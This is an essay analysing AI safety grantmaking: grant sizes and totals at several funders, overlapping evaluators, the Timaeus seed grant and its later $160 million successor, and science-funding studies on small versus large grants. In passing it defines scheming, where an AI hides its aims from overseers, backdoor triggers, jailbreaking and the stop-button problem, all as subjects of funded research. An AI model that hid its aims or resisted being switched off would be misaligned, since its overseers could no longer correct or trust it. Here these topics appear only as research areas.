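The Long-Term Future Fund's public database lists 700 grants worth $30.6 million, while a payout chart in EA Funds' data shows 823 worth $35.5 million. The 123 missing grants averaged about $40,000, so leaving them out barely changes the average grant size. Some omissions are deliberate, and EA Funds also plans to keep sensitive Transformative AI Fund grants out of the database, though it will count them in its totals.

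Coefficient Giving's database has larger gaps, omitting both the $160 million for Resolution and the more than $70 million for Redwood Research. Even without them, the two funds' 2026 grants average about $3.3 million.

Funders also revise their figures. The Long-Term Future Fund's recorded spending for 2026 rose from $0.3 million to $0.69 million in two weeks, when EA Funds added seven back-dated grants. One of Coefficient Giving's two funds lowered its reported 2025 total from $97 million to $85 million over a similar period. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lowered its 2026 total by about $1.4 million soon after announcing it, and withdrew at least one recommendation.

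Recipients may never receive the full amount of a recommended grant. Of the $34.33 million in the 2025 round, $9.71 million was in matching pledges, which recipients can collect only if they raise money elsewhere. Even if they had collected none of the matching money, the average grant would have been $280,000.

Adding the funders' totals together counts some money twice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $21.29 million total for the second half of 2023 includes $9.62 million from another program, Lightspeed Grants. Coefficient Giving's $25.6 million grant to BlueDot appears in one set of records, and the grants BlueDot makes appear in another. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, makes some of its grants through Manifund.

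These problems make any estimate of the field's total spending unreliable, but they are much too small to explain the gap between Manifund's $15,000 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $549,000.

### Several grants to one project

When several grants go to the same project, the average grant size makes the money look more thinly spread than it is. In Manifund's 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026, 14 regrantors made 146 grants worth almost $2 million. The median grant was about $6,500. But the grants went to only 88 projects, and eight of them received $1.11 million, or 56% of the money. The other 80 projects averaged about $11,000 each.

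Some of the stacking came from several regrantors choosing the same project. This happened with 25 projects, which received nearly two thirds of the money. Forethought received the largest total, $365,000 from five regrantors. In other cases, one regrantor funded the same project repeatedly. Joel Becker made four grants totaling $72,000 over about six months to AI Digest, which produces interactive explainers about AI. Three other regrantors brought the total to $97,000. Any one of Becker's $10,000 grants, seen alone, would make the project look poorly funded.

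Regrantors also gave to organizations that had much larger backers. These grants may be good uses of money, but they aren't seed grants. At least seven recipients in this cycle also appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list. They received about $695,000, or 35% of the regranted money, and were due $5.5 million from the Fund. The team behind the *AI 2027* scenario received three regrants of $5,000 each in May 2025, and $2.04 million in that year's Survival and Flourishing Fund round.

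One reason is that regrantors don't always find enough of what they set out to fund. Marius Hobbhahn had wanted to support individuals studying scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims from its overseers. In December 2025 Hobbhahn gave $25,000, about half of the remaining budget, to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. Hobbhahn acknowledged that this was outside the intended category but thought Lightcone's event venue was worth supporting.

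Regrantors varied a lot in how thinly they spread their budgets. Ryan Kidd made 38 grants averaging about $5,600. Ethan Perez made two, $100,000 to Forethought and $10,000 to the research organization Transluce. Nanda and Becker together directed about 40% of the cycle's money. The program's low average grant size is therefore due in good part to how a few people chose to give.

### How much went to agendas

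Sorting the 88 projects by their titles and descriptions gives a rough idea of what the money was for.

| Purpose | Projects | Money | Largest recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical and theoretical research | 30 | $610,000 | Lyptus Research, a new group in Sydney, $150,000 |
| Strategy and governance research | 5 | $410,000 | Forethought, $365,000 |
| Media and public communication | 12 | $370,000 | A feature film about people gradually losing power to AI, $100,000 |
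| Software, websites and services for the field | 7 | $280,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure, $135,000 |
| Training, events and careers | 20 | $270,000 | Apart Research, $115,000 |
| Other | 14 | $40,000 | Two projects with $10,000 each |

Some of these choices are debatable. AI Digest counts as media here, but it also runs experiments with AI agents. Counting it as research instead would raise research's share from about 51% to 56%.

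Research took about half of the money, or $1.02 million, but $420,000 of that went to Forethought, Transluce and the *AI 2027* team, which were already established. The other 32 research projects shared about $600,000, or 30% of the cycle's money. This is a generous upper limit on what went to seeding new agendas, because it includes single papers and small experiments.

A stricter estimate counts only the six of the 32 projects that got at least $25,000, the amount that EA Funds says often determines whether a pilot runs. Besides Lyptus, they include an $80,000 project on acausal interactions, in which agents affect one another's choices through reasoning, without any contact. Another got $40,000 to study how to build an AI's model of the world separately from the rest of the system. The six received about $370,000 in total, or 19% of the cycle's funding.

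The remaining 26 research projects averaged less than $9,000 each. That pays for about a month of work at $100,000 per researcher per year, the low end of Hobbhahn's range for new organizations. The money would clearly be spread too thin if all 26 were attempts to start an agenda, but several of the titles describe a limited job, such as stress-testing a set of methods for auditing AI models or writing a paper on whether language models plan ahead. A few thousand dollars for computing can be enough to finish a job like that. Some of the 26 may also have had other funding that doesn't appear on Manifund's site.

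The dilution argument applies to at most about a third of this cycle's money, and the seeding argument applies to not much more, because most of the money went to existing organizations, communication, tools and training. The Long-Term Future Fund may have been different, since its typical recipients were individuals and very small teams, and its larger average grant would pay for about five months at the same rate.

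### How many separate bets

Having many funders protects good agendas only if they don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose each of five funders has a 60% chance of overlooking a good agenda. If they judge independently, the chance that all five overlook it is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If they all rely on the same person's opinion, the chance is 60%.

Real funders are somewhere between fully independent and all following one opinion. Let *q* be the chance that one funder overlooks the agenda, *n* the number of funders, and *s* the chance that they all follow a single opinion. The chance that nobody funds the agenda is then *s* × *q* + (1 − *s*) × *q*ⁿ. If *q* is 0.6 and *s* is 0.5, all five of five funders overlook the agenda 34% of the time, hardly better than the 36% for two fully independent funders.

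A shared donor is one possible source of such dependence. Tallinn was the only funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. In the 2026 Main Round, Tallinn is paying $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million. They also offered about $15 million between them for the first round of Lightcone Commons, which reached a final total of about $45 million. Nobody has published how much of that total each funder gave, but even if Tallinn and Moskovitz gave no more than they offered, they supplied about $78 million of the roughly $108 million in the two rounds.

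These two donors could cut funding for many projects at once, but they let evaluators choose most of the grants, so they don't impose a single taste. The 2025 round had three panels of evaluators, the Main, Freedom and Fairness Tracks. Of the 88 grants, 33 had support from only one panel, so one donor was paying for several quite different sets of preferences.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also begun to give more weight to the average view. Its software includes a "Synthetic Mean Recommender," a simulated evaluator that averages the real evaluators' curves and allocates money as they do. An unusual agenda with only one enthusiastic supporter gets little from this averaging. The simulated evaluator accounted for 10% of the money in 2025 and 16% in the 2026 Main Round. In 2025, nearly half of its share went to four organizations that each received more than $750,000 in total: FAR AI,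 GovAI, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism and Palisade Research.

Shared evaluators are a more serious problem for the claim that many funders make many separate bets. At least seven of the 15 evaluators whom Lightcone Commons had confirmed by November 2026 also choose grants elsewhere, or did until recently:

- Caleb Parikh led the Long-Term Future Fund and advises the Transformative AI Fund, which Lowe Lundin runs. Both evaluate for Lightcone Commons.
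- Oliver Habryka was also a Long-Term Future Fund manager. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, quotes Habryka as having helped distribute more than $150 million through four earlier programs, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund.
- Zvi Mowshowitz has been an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times, and Nate Soares was one in 2025.
- Richard Ngo is a Manifund regrantor, and Scott Alexander runs ACX Grants.

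The applications also overlap. Lightcone Commons imported recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai. This saves applicants time, and a project that one funder overlooked gets another chance, though sometimes with the same evaluator.

Some of these people also work for organizations that receive grants. Two of the six Main Track evaluators in 2025, Soares and Malo Bourgon, help lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was awarded $1.61 million that year. Only $46,000 of it came from the Main Track, and the rest came from the Freedom Track. A funder with several panels can handle a conflict this way, but conflicts that arise from friendship are harder to handle. Lightcone Commons waived its fees on the Long-Term Future Fund's contribution, partly to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter on *Closing the LTFF* replied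 that the more important conflict is over who gets the money. The commenter expected many recipients to be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them, and thought this inevitable and acceptable in a small field as long as people admit it.

None of this proves that the evaluators think alike. Habryka and other Long-Term Future Fund managers disagreed fairly often, and for Lightcone Commons, Mowshowitz plans to judge only subjects he is familiar with, which should leave more room for other people's opinions. A direct test would compare how the same evaluators rated the same applications at different funders, but the funders don't publish those ratings.

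The clearest examples of separate bets in the public records are the 63 projects in Manifund's 2025 cycle that only one regrantor backed. Excluding Lyptus, these projects received an average of about $9,000.

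## What became of the early grants

Most projects in Manifund's 2025 cycle are too recent to judge. The grants its regrantors made in 2023 and those the Long-Term Future Fund made from 2018 on have had time to succeed or fail. The best-documented of these grants went to Timaeus, a research group that began with $143,200 and has since merged into an organization with a $160 million grant.

### Timaeus, from a six-month test to a merger

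Timaeus works on developmental interpretability, which follows an AI model through training, whereas most interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a finished model do. It looks for points at which the model's inner workings reorganize, which the founders call phase transitions, after abrupt physical changes such as water freezing. According to Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, the hope is to catch deception or a dangerous ability as it forms and intervene early.

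The group's main tool is the local learning coefficient, which comes from singular learning theory. A model's behavior depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and the coefficient measures roughly how far they can shift before the model behaves differently. The weights can shift further when the model has learned a simple solution than when it has learned a complicated one, so researchers can use the coefficient to track the solution's complexity during training.

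In 2023 the founders proposed a six-month project on Manifund to test whether this was a viable line of research. They planned to look for phase transitions in toy models, then in models that researchers already partly understood. According to Timaeus (2024), it was unclear whether anyone could estimate the theory's central quantities at a useful scale, or whether its predictions held for realistic models. The founders had already done a lot of groundwork, including a summit for about 140 people online and 40 in person.

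Four regrantors paid for the test, and larger funders followed.

| Date | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Four Manifund regrantors | $143,200 |
| Fall 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $455,000 |
| 2024 | Donors to a second request on Manifund | $80,680 |
| January 2025 | Open Philanthropy, in two grants | $1,557,000 |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving (the same funder, renamed) | about $2 million |
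| 2026 | Coefficient Giving, to Resolution | $160 million |

The January 2025 figure comes from *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025), a record kept by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. It probably refers to the $1.5 million grant in Manifund's account, which also lists the $2 million grant. The table leaves out smaller sums from the Long-Term Future Fund and others. Timaeus (2025) describes growing from four people to eight, with around $2.5 million for that year.

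In June 2026 Timaeus announced its merger with alignment researchers from UK AISI to form Resolution. Resolution's funding from Coefficient Giving is $160 million, of which $108 million is a base and the rest is conditional. Resolution reports that the process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

The seed grant helped start an agenda that others could join. Shallow Review estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 50 full-time researchers now work in the area. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organization FAR AI, gives Timaeus some credit for similar work at another group, EleutherAI.

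It's harder to say how good the research is. Timaeus reports that its tools detected phase transitions in small models and revealed hidden stages in larger ones, in which the coefficient changed a lot while the model's error barely changed. By early 2025 the group had scaled its methods to models with billions of weights. Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, concluded that the agenda had proved worth pursuing, but admitted to understanding it only shallowly.

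Gleave praised the team but hadn't studied its research in depth, and was wary of elegant theories that explain little in practice. Gleave was an informal adviser to Timaeus, and its founder, Jesse Hoogland, worked from FAR AI's office space. If Resolution's founders are right about nonprofit theory groups, Timaeus had not yet changed how companies build the most advanced models.

The second request on Manifund had a much less impressive outcome. In Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, the group asked for $670,000 to apply its methods to practical safety problems, and it received 12% of that. Hoogland reported on the four planned projects in August 2026, more than a year after the funded work had stopped:

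- Timaeus never built its planned detector for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Someone else later built a successful one using a closely related method.
- It didn't carry out a project on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety training, though it studied related questions.
- A project on tests that look beyond a model's behavior led to an unpublished study, and some of the ideas went into a later paper.
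- Work on why training favors simple solutions led to a position paper and a 2026 conference paper.

An evaluator who checked this grant against its proposal would probably judge it a disappointment. Yet Timaeus's first grant is Manifund's leading success. The missed targets don't show that the $80,680 was wasted, because research often changes direction and the group had other funding.

### The 53-fold return

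Manifund calculated what the first funders would have earned if Timaeus had been a startup. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. Manifund credits it with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, which is 53 times what it raised. At the same multiple, the regrantors' $143,200 would now be worth $7.6 million. Manifund's regranting budget to date was $5.2 million, so it concludes that this one grant would more than pay for the program.

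The regrants were 23.9% of the money Timaeus raised in 2023, so they account for 23.9% of whatever credit Timaeus deserves for Resolution's grant. If *s* is Timaeus's share of the credit and *G* is the size of the grant, the regrants are worth 0.239 × *s* × *G*. With *G* at $160 million, they cover the $5.2 million budget only if *s* is at least about 14%.

| Assumption | Value of the regrants |
|---|---|
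| Timaeus gets 20% of $160 million (Manifund's version) | $7.6 million |
| Timaeus gets 57% of $160 million | $21.8 million |
| Timaeus gets 10% of $160 million | $3.8 million |
| Timaeus gets 20% of the $108 million base | $5.2 million |
| Manifund's version, but later funders dilute the first ones | $3.9 million |
| Manifund's version, but every dollar gets equal credit | at most $1.1 million |

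The 57% is the share of Resolution's named founding team that came from Timaeus, four of seven people. Manifund chose 20% as a conservative figure because Geoffrey Irving, who came from UK AISI, may deserve much of the credit. It would be better to set the share by estimating how much less Coefficient Giving would have given Resolution without Timaeus, but nobody has published such an estimate. The other $52 million is conditional, and if only the base is counted, the program roughly breaks even.

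In the row on dilution, Manifund takes the startup comparison more literally and assumes that Timaeus would have sold the same amount of equity every year. Startups usually raise money by issuing new shares, which leaves earlier investors with a smaller part of the company. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of itself this way in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the 2023 funders would have kept 0.8³, or about 51%, of their original stake.

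The last row drops the comparison and gives early funders no extra credit. Timaeus had raised at least $4.3 million before the merger, and the regrants were about 3% of that. Even under this assumption, the regrants would be worth more than seven times what they cost. Timaeus looks like an excellent grant in every row, but whether its value covers the cost of everyone else's grants depends on the assumptions.

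These rows don't show what would have happened without the regrants. Richardson, writing for Manifund in 2025, thought Timaeus would probably have received its later funding anyway, though this wasn't guaranteed. The 2023 proposal supports that view, because the founders had already applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and to Lightspeed Grants. Austin Chen's account also supports it. He recalled that regrantors played a "game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo Research, since everyone thought both groups were obviously good but it wasn't clear who should spend their budget on them.

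A counterfactual estimate would credit the regrants with the full $32 million, multiplied by the chance that Timaeus would have failed without them. That chance would have to be at least 16% to cover the program's budget. At 5%, the regrants would be worth $1.6 million. Richardson's "probable" is compatible with either percentage.

Hoogland more modestly claims that the regrants let the group start months earlier. Hoogland was also "pretty sure" that public backing from known researchers helped persuade the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others to fund the group, an effect that economists have tried to measure for scientific grants. If Hoogland is right, the later grants were partly a result of the first one and aren't independent proof that it was good.

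Treating later funding as the return has a more basic problem. A startup's valuation is an estimate of the profits its owners will receive, whereas a grant is money spent in the hope of getting useful research. If Resolution's research fails, the regrants will still have earned 53 times their value by Manifund's method, even though they helped direct $32 million to work that failed.

Coefficient Giving would also have spent at least some of that $32 million on something else. If its next-best project was 80% as good, having Timaeus to fund would be worth about $6.4 million, and a 16% chance that the regrants made this possible would be worth about $1 million. The gain would be larger if good projects were so scarce that the money would otherwise have gone unspent.

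How much a group raises also depends on how much funders have to spend. Timaeus raised its first money in the year after FTX collapsed, while Resolution raised its grant during a boom. A group whose work hadn't improved could have raised several times more in 2026 than in 2023. Expensive research also attracts more follow-on funding, since an agenda that needs only two theorists will never attract $160 million, however well it goes.

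Timaeus's later funding shows that a large funder, with three years of its work to look at, wanted much more of it. The argument that small grants seed research agendas depends on this happening at least sometimes.

### Other regrants that Manifund counts as successes

Manifund names several other successes, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming. Three regrantors gave Apollo $335,000 between August and December 2023. Apollo had launched that May with eight people and now has around forty. It has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. But it had already received about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so these weren't seed grants, as Manifund acknowledges. Manifund estimates a tenfold return, based on its own guess that Apollo's new for-profit company raised about $20 million in 2026.

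Two much smaller grants from July 2023 are better evidence for seeding. Neuronpedia received $2,500, its first funding, when it was still a plan for a game. It became a set of free interpretability tools that researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic use. Its later donors included the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Joseph Bloom, who had been working independently for six months, received $25,000 to continue for six more. Bloom released the software library SAE Lens, worked with DeepMind on another set of interpretability tools, and now leads work on model transparency at UK AISI.

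Bloom's grant is a counterexample to the claim that a lone researcher on six months' pay produces little. Software may suit this kind of grant unusually well, because people across the field can use a library without joining its author's project. Bloom and Neuronpedia received separate grants but ended up working together, so Bloom wasn't alone for long.

After Neuronpedia, the smallest grant to succeed was $7,200 to Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness, in October 2023. Joel Becker had learned that Long had ideas for experiments and good contacts at AI companies but wasn't sure whether to ask the companies for access. The money paid for Long to spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and carried out an outside welfare evaluation of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.

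Long called the grant "absolutely clutch." It may have kept Long from taking a job that would have prevented Eleos from being founded, or Long may have founded Eleos anyway. Manifund's method can't distinguish between these possibilities. If this grant alone counts as the first round of funding, the method gives a return of about 280 times, far higher than for Timaeus. The figure is so high mainly because the grant was so small.

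The regrant for the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, succeeded by paying for a finished product, whose value doesn't depend on whether a larger funder came along later. In January 2024 the regrantor Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave $190,000 to a project by a PhD student and an undergraduate. They used it to pay consultants to write about 3,600 questions that test whether a model has knowledge useful for building weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. Researchers who try to make models forget such knowledge now use WMDP as their standard test.

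ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, was running part-time on $35,000 a year when it received its first outside funding, about $38,000 from Becker and Hubinger between September 2023 and August 2024. It now has five full-time staff and several funders, including Coefficient Giving. It is a good example of a small grant that led to a larger organization, though it is a media outlet and not a research agenda.

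These successes received about $741,000 in total, a seventh of the regranting budget. Apollo and WMDP received more than two thirds of that. The remaining $216,000 or so went to projects with little or no earlier outside funding, and two thirds of it went to Timaeus.

### Regrants that fit the program poorly

In 2025 Richardson also described three regrants that Manifund thought were a poor fit:

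- Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI to pilot a new benchmark. The proposal was confidential, so other funders could learn little from it, and Epoch already had large backers. Richardson also worried that the benchmark would help companies make AI more capable.
- Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publishing platform at the Center for AI Safety, now called AI Frontiers. Donors who wanted to support the center could have given to it directly, without going through a regrantor.
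- Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French organization that works on managing AI risks. Richardson thought its leaders might lack the experience to manage such fast growth.

Two regrantors disagreed. Hendrycks objected that AI Frontiers had been public for only a couple of weeks, and suggested WMDP as a fairer example of a similar grant. Gleave pointed out that SaferAI was one of very few groups with any influence on EU AI policy, and that it couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money.

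Chen added that each of the three grants was for at least $100,000, came from a single very busy regrantor, and went to an established organization that already had plenty of money. WMDP largely matches this pattern, and a year later it was on Manifund's list of successes. Chen warned against relying on the pattern too much, because an organization with a good record can sometimes use the next dollar better than a new organization can.

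Manifund was judging whether regranting was the right way to fund these projects. Chen said it wasn't calling the grants bad, and all three were too recent or too secret to have public results. The grants total $550,000 and include none of the small grants at the center of the argument over dilution, so they don't show how often a $10,000 grant to an unknown researcher produces nothing.

Richardson describes one small grant with mixed results, for Gavin Leech's 2024 survey. Leech asked for between $8,000 and $17,000. Two regrantors gave $9,000, Open Philanthropy $5,000 and other donors $12,000. The survey came out but drew about half as many upvotes as the previous year's, and Leech never made the polished version for policymakers, which Open Philanthropy had declined to fund. Richardson would still have made the grant knowing all this, but Neel Nanda, one of the two regrantors, was less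 enthusiastic.

### Evaluations of the Long-Term Future Fund

The only independent attempt to follow up a whole batch of small grants is *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021). It covers the fund's rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, whose recipients had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest and sorted the other 23 by how they had turned out.

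| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations. If all six grants with unclear outcomes had gone well, the figure would be 74%. Those six were larger on average than the rest, at about $48,000 compared with $30,000. Grants that met or beat expectations received between 41% and 76% of the money.

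These figures are rougher than they look. Sempere worked mostly alone, from brief searches of Google and two online forums, and judged each grant against what one might have expected of it, so a long shot can meet expectations without having achieved much. Sempere followed up on some of the unclear cases and found that a few grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. The fund also made fewer grants in those years than it did later, and the grants were different.

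Sempere published only two outcomes in detail, both from outreach grants. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000 over the next two years, though he had other income and nobody knows how many viewers went on to act on AI safety. A community center in Moscow received $50,000, and its organizer said the grant kept it open until it could support itself in 2020. Sempere kept the other evaluations private, partly because a mistaken one could hurt the person evaluated.

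Sempere also noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to perform much better. Timaeus fits this pattern, since its founders had run a summit and published an agenda before anyone funded them. This suggests a seed grant is safer when the applicant has already done some of the work for free. But a fund that followed this rule strictly would miss people who can't afford to work unpaid.

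Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity, recommended the Long-Term Future Fund to donors in *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023). It found that the fund had strong applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them, and room to use more money. It was less impressed by the fund's response times and by how little of its reasoning the fund wrote down. The researchers had about ten working days for each fund, including planning and discussion. They mainly checked how the managers made decisions and didn't measure what the grants had achieved.

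A companion report, *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023), explains that results are hard to measure in this field because experts often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm, much of the work is too new to have a record, and there are no widely accepted measures of success. Longview's fund supports larger projects that are easier for donors to understand. Townsend found no clear reason to prefer either it or the Long-Term Future Fund, so Giving What We Can split the money for this area equally between them. With so little evidence about outcomes, the even split is almost no evidence about whether small grants do more good than large ones.

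One of the fund's best-known failures was a $100,000 grant to Lone Pine Games in July 2022. The grant was for a video game about the stop-button problem, the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off. Almost two years later there was no sign of the game. Habryka, who had evaluated the application, agreed the grant looked bad in retrospect, but said most such early-stage projects fail. He also pointed out that funders had more money than good projects at the time. Parikh believed the developer had put in the promised hours.

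The managers also disagreed about what would have counted as success. Linchuan Zhang doubted that games were worth funding, because even a very popular one about an AI that makes paperclips had left almost no traceable long-term effects. Habryka knew several people who had picked up ideas about AI safety from that game, and thought it would probably have been worth more than $100,000.

When Asya Bergal stepped down as chair of the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023, she listed seven of its grants as "great", including one to MATS, the training program where Hubinger mentored Hoogland. The fund also gave money directly to Timaeus, so it could claim some of the credit for Resolution's $160 million too. If MATS, its funders, the regrantors and the Survival and Flourishing Fund each claimed credit for everything that would have been impossible without them, the total would be far more than $160 million.

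### Grants with no published outcome

Manifund's regrantors and the Long-Term Future Fund have made more than 1,150 grants between them. Some are known successes, but most of the rest have no published outcome. Manifund chose its list of successes partly by asking Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank the regrants in retrospect, then using the top five and the eighth. Any such ranking will favor projects that became famous, and it can't show how many grants were needed to produce them.

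Timaeus received a second, larger grant within months of its first, so it spent very little time below a useful scale. No one lists the projects that stopped early, whether they ran out of money too soon or a larger funder sensibly turned them down, and that gap matters for both views of small grants.

Some of the information already exists. Parikh said in 2024 that grantees of the Long-Term Future Fund sent in progress reports every six months. The fund had also commissioned some retrospective evaluation, but its managers were unhappy with the results and were looking for a better method. When the fund closed two years later, Parikh said its track record mostly reflected particular people's judgement, but did not say how the grants had turned out. Manifund publishes grantees' own reports, including the one in which Hoogland discussed the four unfinished projects.

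A researcher could learn a lot by reading reports on 50 randomly chosen grants and contacting the recipients. If 10 had led to useful work, the true rate would probably be between about 10% and 30%. The sample might well miss the rare large successes, but those are easy to find, so the researcher could count them separately.

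## What studies of science funding show about small and large grants

Governments and large foundations have tracked the results of their research grants far more thoroughly than AI safety funders have. Some also keep records on rejected applicants, so researchers can compare those who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, a method economists call a regression discontinuity design. Because reviewers can't rank people precisely, applicants just above and just below the cutoff are probably about equally good, and any later difference between them is probably due to the grant. The method gives no direct evidence about applicants far from the cutoff.

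### A small grant and a large one for energy companies

The US government's Small Business Innovation Research program funds small companies in two steps to develop new technology. In 2013, a Phase 1 grant provided up to $150,000 for about nine months of work to test whether an idea was feasible. Companies that made progress could then apply for a Phase 2 grant of up to $1 million over two years.

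*Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) covers more than 4,500 companies that applied for grants from two Department of Energy offices between 1995 and 2013. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would get a grant. On average, a competition had 11 applicants and fewer than two winners.

A Phase 1 grant raised a company's later patents, weighted by citations, by about 250%, adding about 30 to an average of 12. It also raised employment by about 19% and revenue by about 15%. *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) found that the grant roughly doubled a company's chance of raising venture capital. An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), put that chance at 10% without the grant and 19% with it.

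The Phase 2 grant had much less effect per dollar. It doubled citation-weighted patents from an average of 20, and had no statistically significant effect on employment, revenue or wages. By these figures, Phase 1 added about 20 citation-weighted patents per $100,000 and Phase 2 added about 2. The Phase 2 estimate may still be too high. Each competition had too few Phase 2 applicants to compare only those near the cutoff, so Howell compared all the winners with all the losers, and the winners were probably better companies to begin with.

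Every Phase 2 applicant had already received Phase 1 money, so the comparison shows only that the next $1 million did less than the first $150,000. It doesn't show that a new company would gain little from $1 million. The Phase 1 estimate also includes any effect of Phase 2 on the companies that went on to win it.

The effect on patents was larger for young companies and for those with few or no patents, and it shrank by about 20% with each award a company had already received from the program. This gives funders some reason to prefer a first grant to a new group over a fourth grant to a familiar one.

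These results support seed grants, but fairly large ones. The $150,000 grants in Howell's study are more than three times the Long-Term Future Fund's average and ten times the average Manifund regrant, so the study can't show whether $15,000 is enough to get a project started. Energy companies can also turn to many competing investors after a successful test, while an AI safety nonprofit has only a few donors to ask.

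Investors and founders told Howell that applying to the program can take one or two employees two months of full-time work. At that rate, applicants together put in between one and two person-years of work for every grant awarded.

### Early awards and later awards

The Dutch national research council's Veni grant gives €250,000 to researchers who have recently finished a PhD. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared applicants just above and just below the funding line. Later, 26% of the narrow winners won the council's mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the narrow losers. After eight years, the winners had received on average about €180,000 more research funding than the losers, not counting the Veni grant itself. By 2018, 28% of the winners had become full professors, compared with 19% of the losers.

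The grant brought the winners further money, but they didn't publish more papers than the losers, and other researchers didn't cite their work more often. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse about giving more to those who already have.

Part of the gap arose because fewer of the losers applied for the mid-career grant. Only 40% of them did, compared with 59% of the winners, and this wasn't because they had left academia or the country. Among those who applied, about 25% of the earlier losers and 44% of the earlier winners succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners but succeeded at their own rate, about 15% of them would have won, which would have closed roughly a third of the gap. If we instead assume that both groups succeed at the winners' rate, the difference in applications explains about half of the gap.

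Bol and colleagues suspect that reviewers treated the earlier award as a sign of quality, but acknowledge that winners may have had more time to write a good proposal. According to its title, the Dutch article *Geen bewijs voor selectiebias bij Vidi-toekenning na correctie voor zelfselectie* (2019) found no evidence of bias in awarding the mid-career grant after correcting for who chooses to apply.

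A much larger study, covering more than 100,000 applications to 14 programs in four countries, also found that applicants' own choices matter more than reviewers' preferences. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which ran the study, reports in *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science* that early winners get more later funding mainly because they apply more often. Later in their careers, 20% of narrow winners and 18% of narrow losers won funding, a small difference that could be due to chance. Most of these programs had no strict cutoff score, which makes the comparison less reliable than the Dutch one, but the Dutch gap of 16 percentage points now looks unusually large.

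The same study tested the idea that early rejection makes researchers better. *Early-career setback and future career impact* suggests several ways this could happen, such as rejection teaching useful lessons or driving out the less determined. Among researchers who applied again, those who had first been turned down had more citations for their work between applications. But RoRI thinks this is probably because rejected researchers tend to reapply only when their work is going well. An AI safety fund could likewise misjudge the effect of its rejections if it looked only at the people who came back.

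The pattern among British medical researchers is similar to the Dutch one. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) compared 408 winners of early-career awards with 406 unsuccessful finalists. The winners later raised more money, but overall they had no significant advantage in papers or citations. The study adjusts for age, earlier publications and other recorded differences, but reviewers may have noticed strengths that the data don't include.

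Women who won received more citations than women who lost, but there was no such difference among men. In interviews, women who had won stressed the value of protected time, and 14 of the 24 had taken maternity leave during the award. A grant may help most when people would otherwise struggle to find time for research, as many independent AI safety researchers would.

### Revealing quality, buying time or attracting awards

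When a small grant appears to have seeded a project that later won a large one, it could have helped in three different ways. It may have paid for work that showed later funders how good the project was. It may have given the recipient time to do useful work, whether or not a later funder noticed. Or the award itself may have attracted further awards, because funders took it as a recommendation or because winning encouraged the recipient to apply again.

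| What the early grant does | Later funding | The early work |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals quality | Rises for good projects and falls for bad ones | May be useful only as a test |
| Buys time | May rise if funders notice the results | Improves, or there is more of it |
| Attracts further awards | Rises whatever the quality | No better than without the grant |

The Dutch results seem mostly to show that winning one award helps in winning others. In the US energy program, the companies' patents and revenue rose too, and the effects were stronger for companies that were short of money, which suggests that the money itself mattered. Howell concludes that companies benefited by building prototypes, and that investors probably weren't just treating the grant as a sign of quality.

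A prototype can be useful in itself and can also show investors that the technology works, so one grant may both fund development time and reveal the technology's quality. In *The effects of R&D grants*, a study of European companies, Santoleri et al. note that it is hard to separate the value of a grant's money from the value of its endorsement.

The argument for trying many agendas and expanding a few depends on seed grants revealing which agendas are good. It fails if larger funders just follow earlier awards. Timaeus's later funding fits all three explanations.

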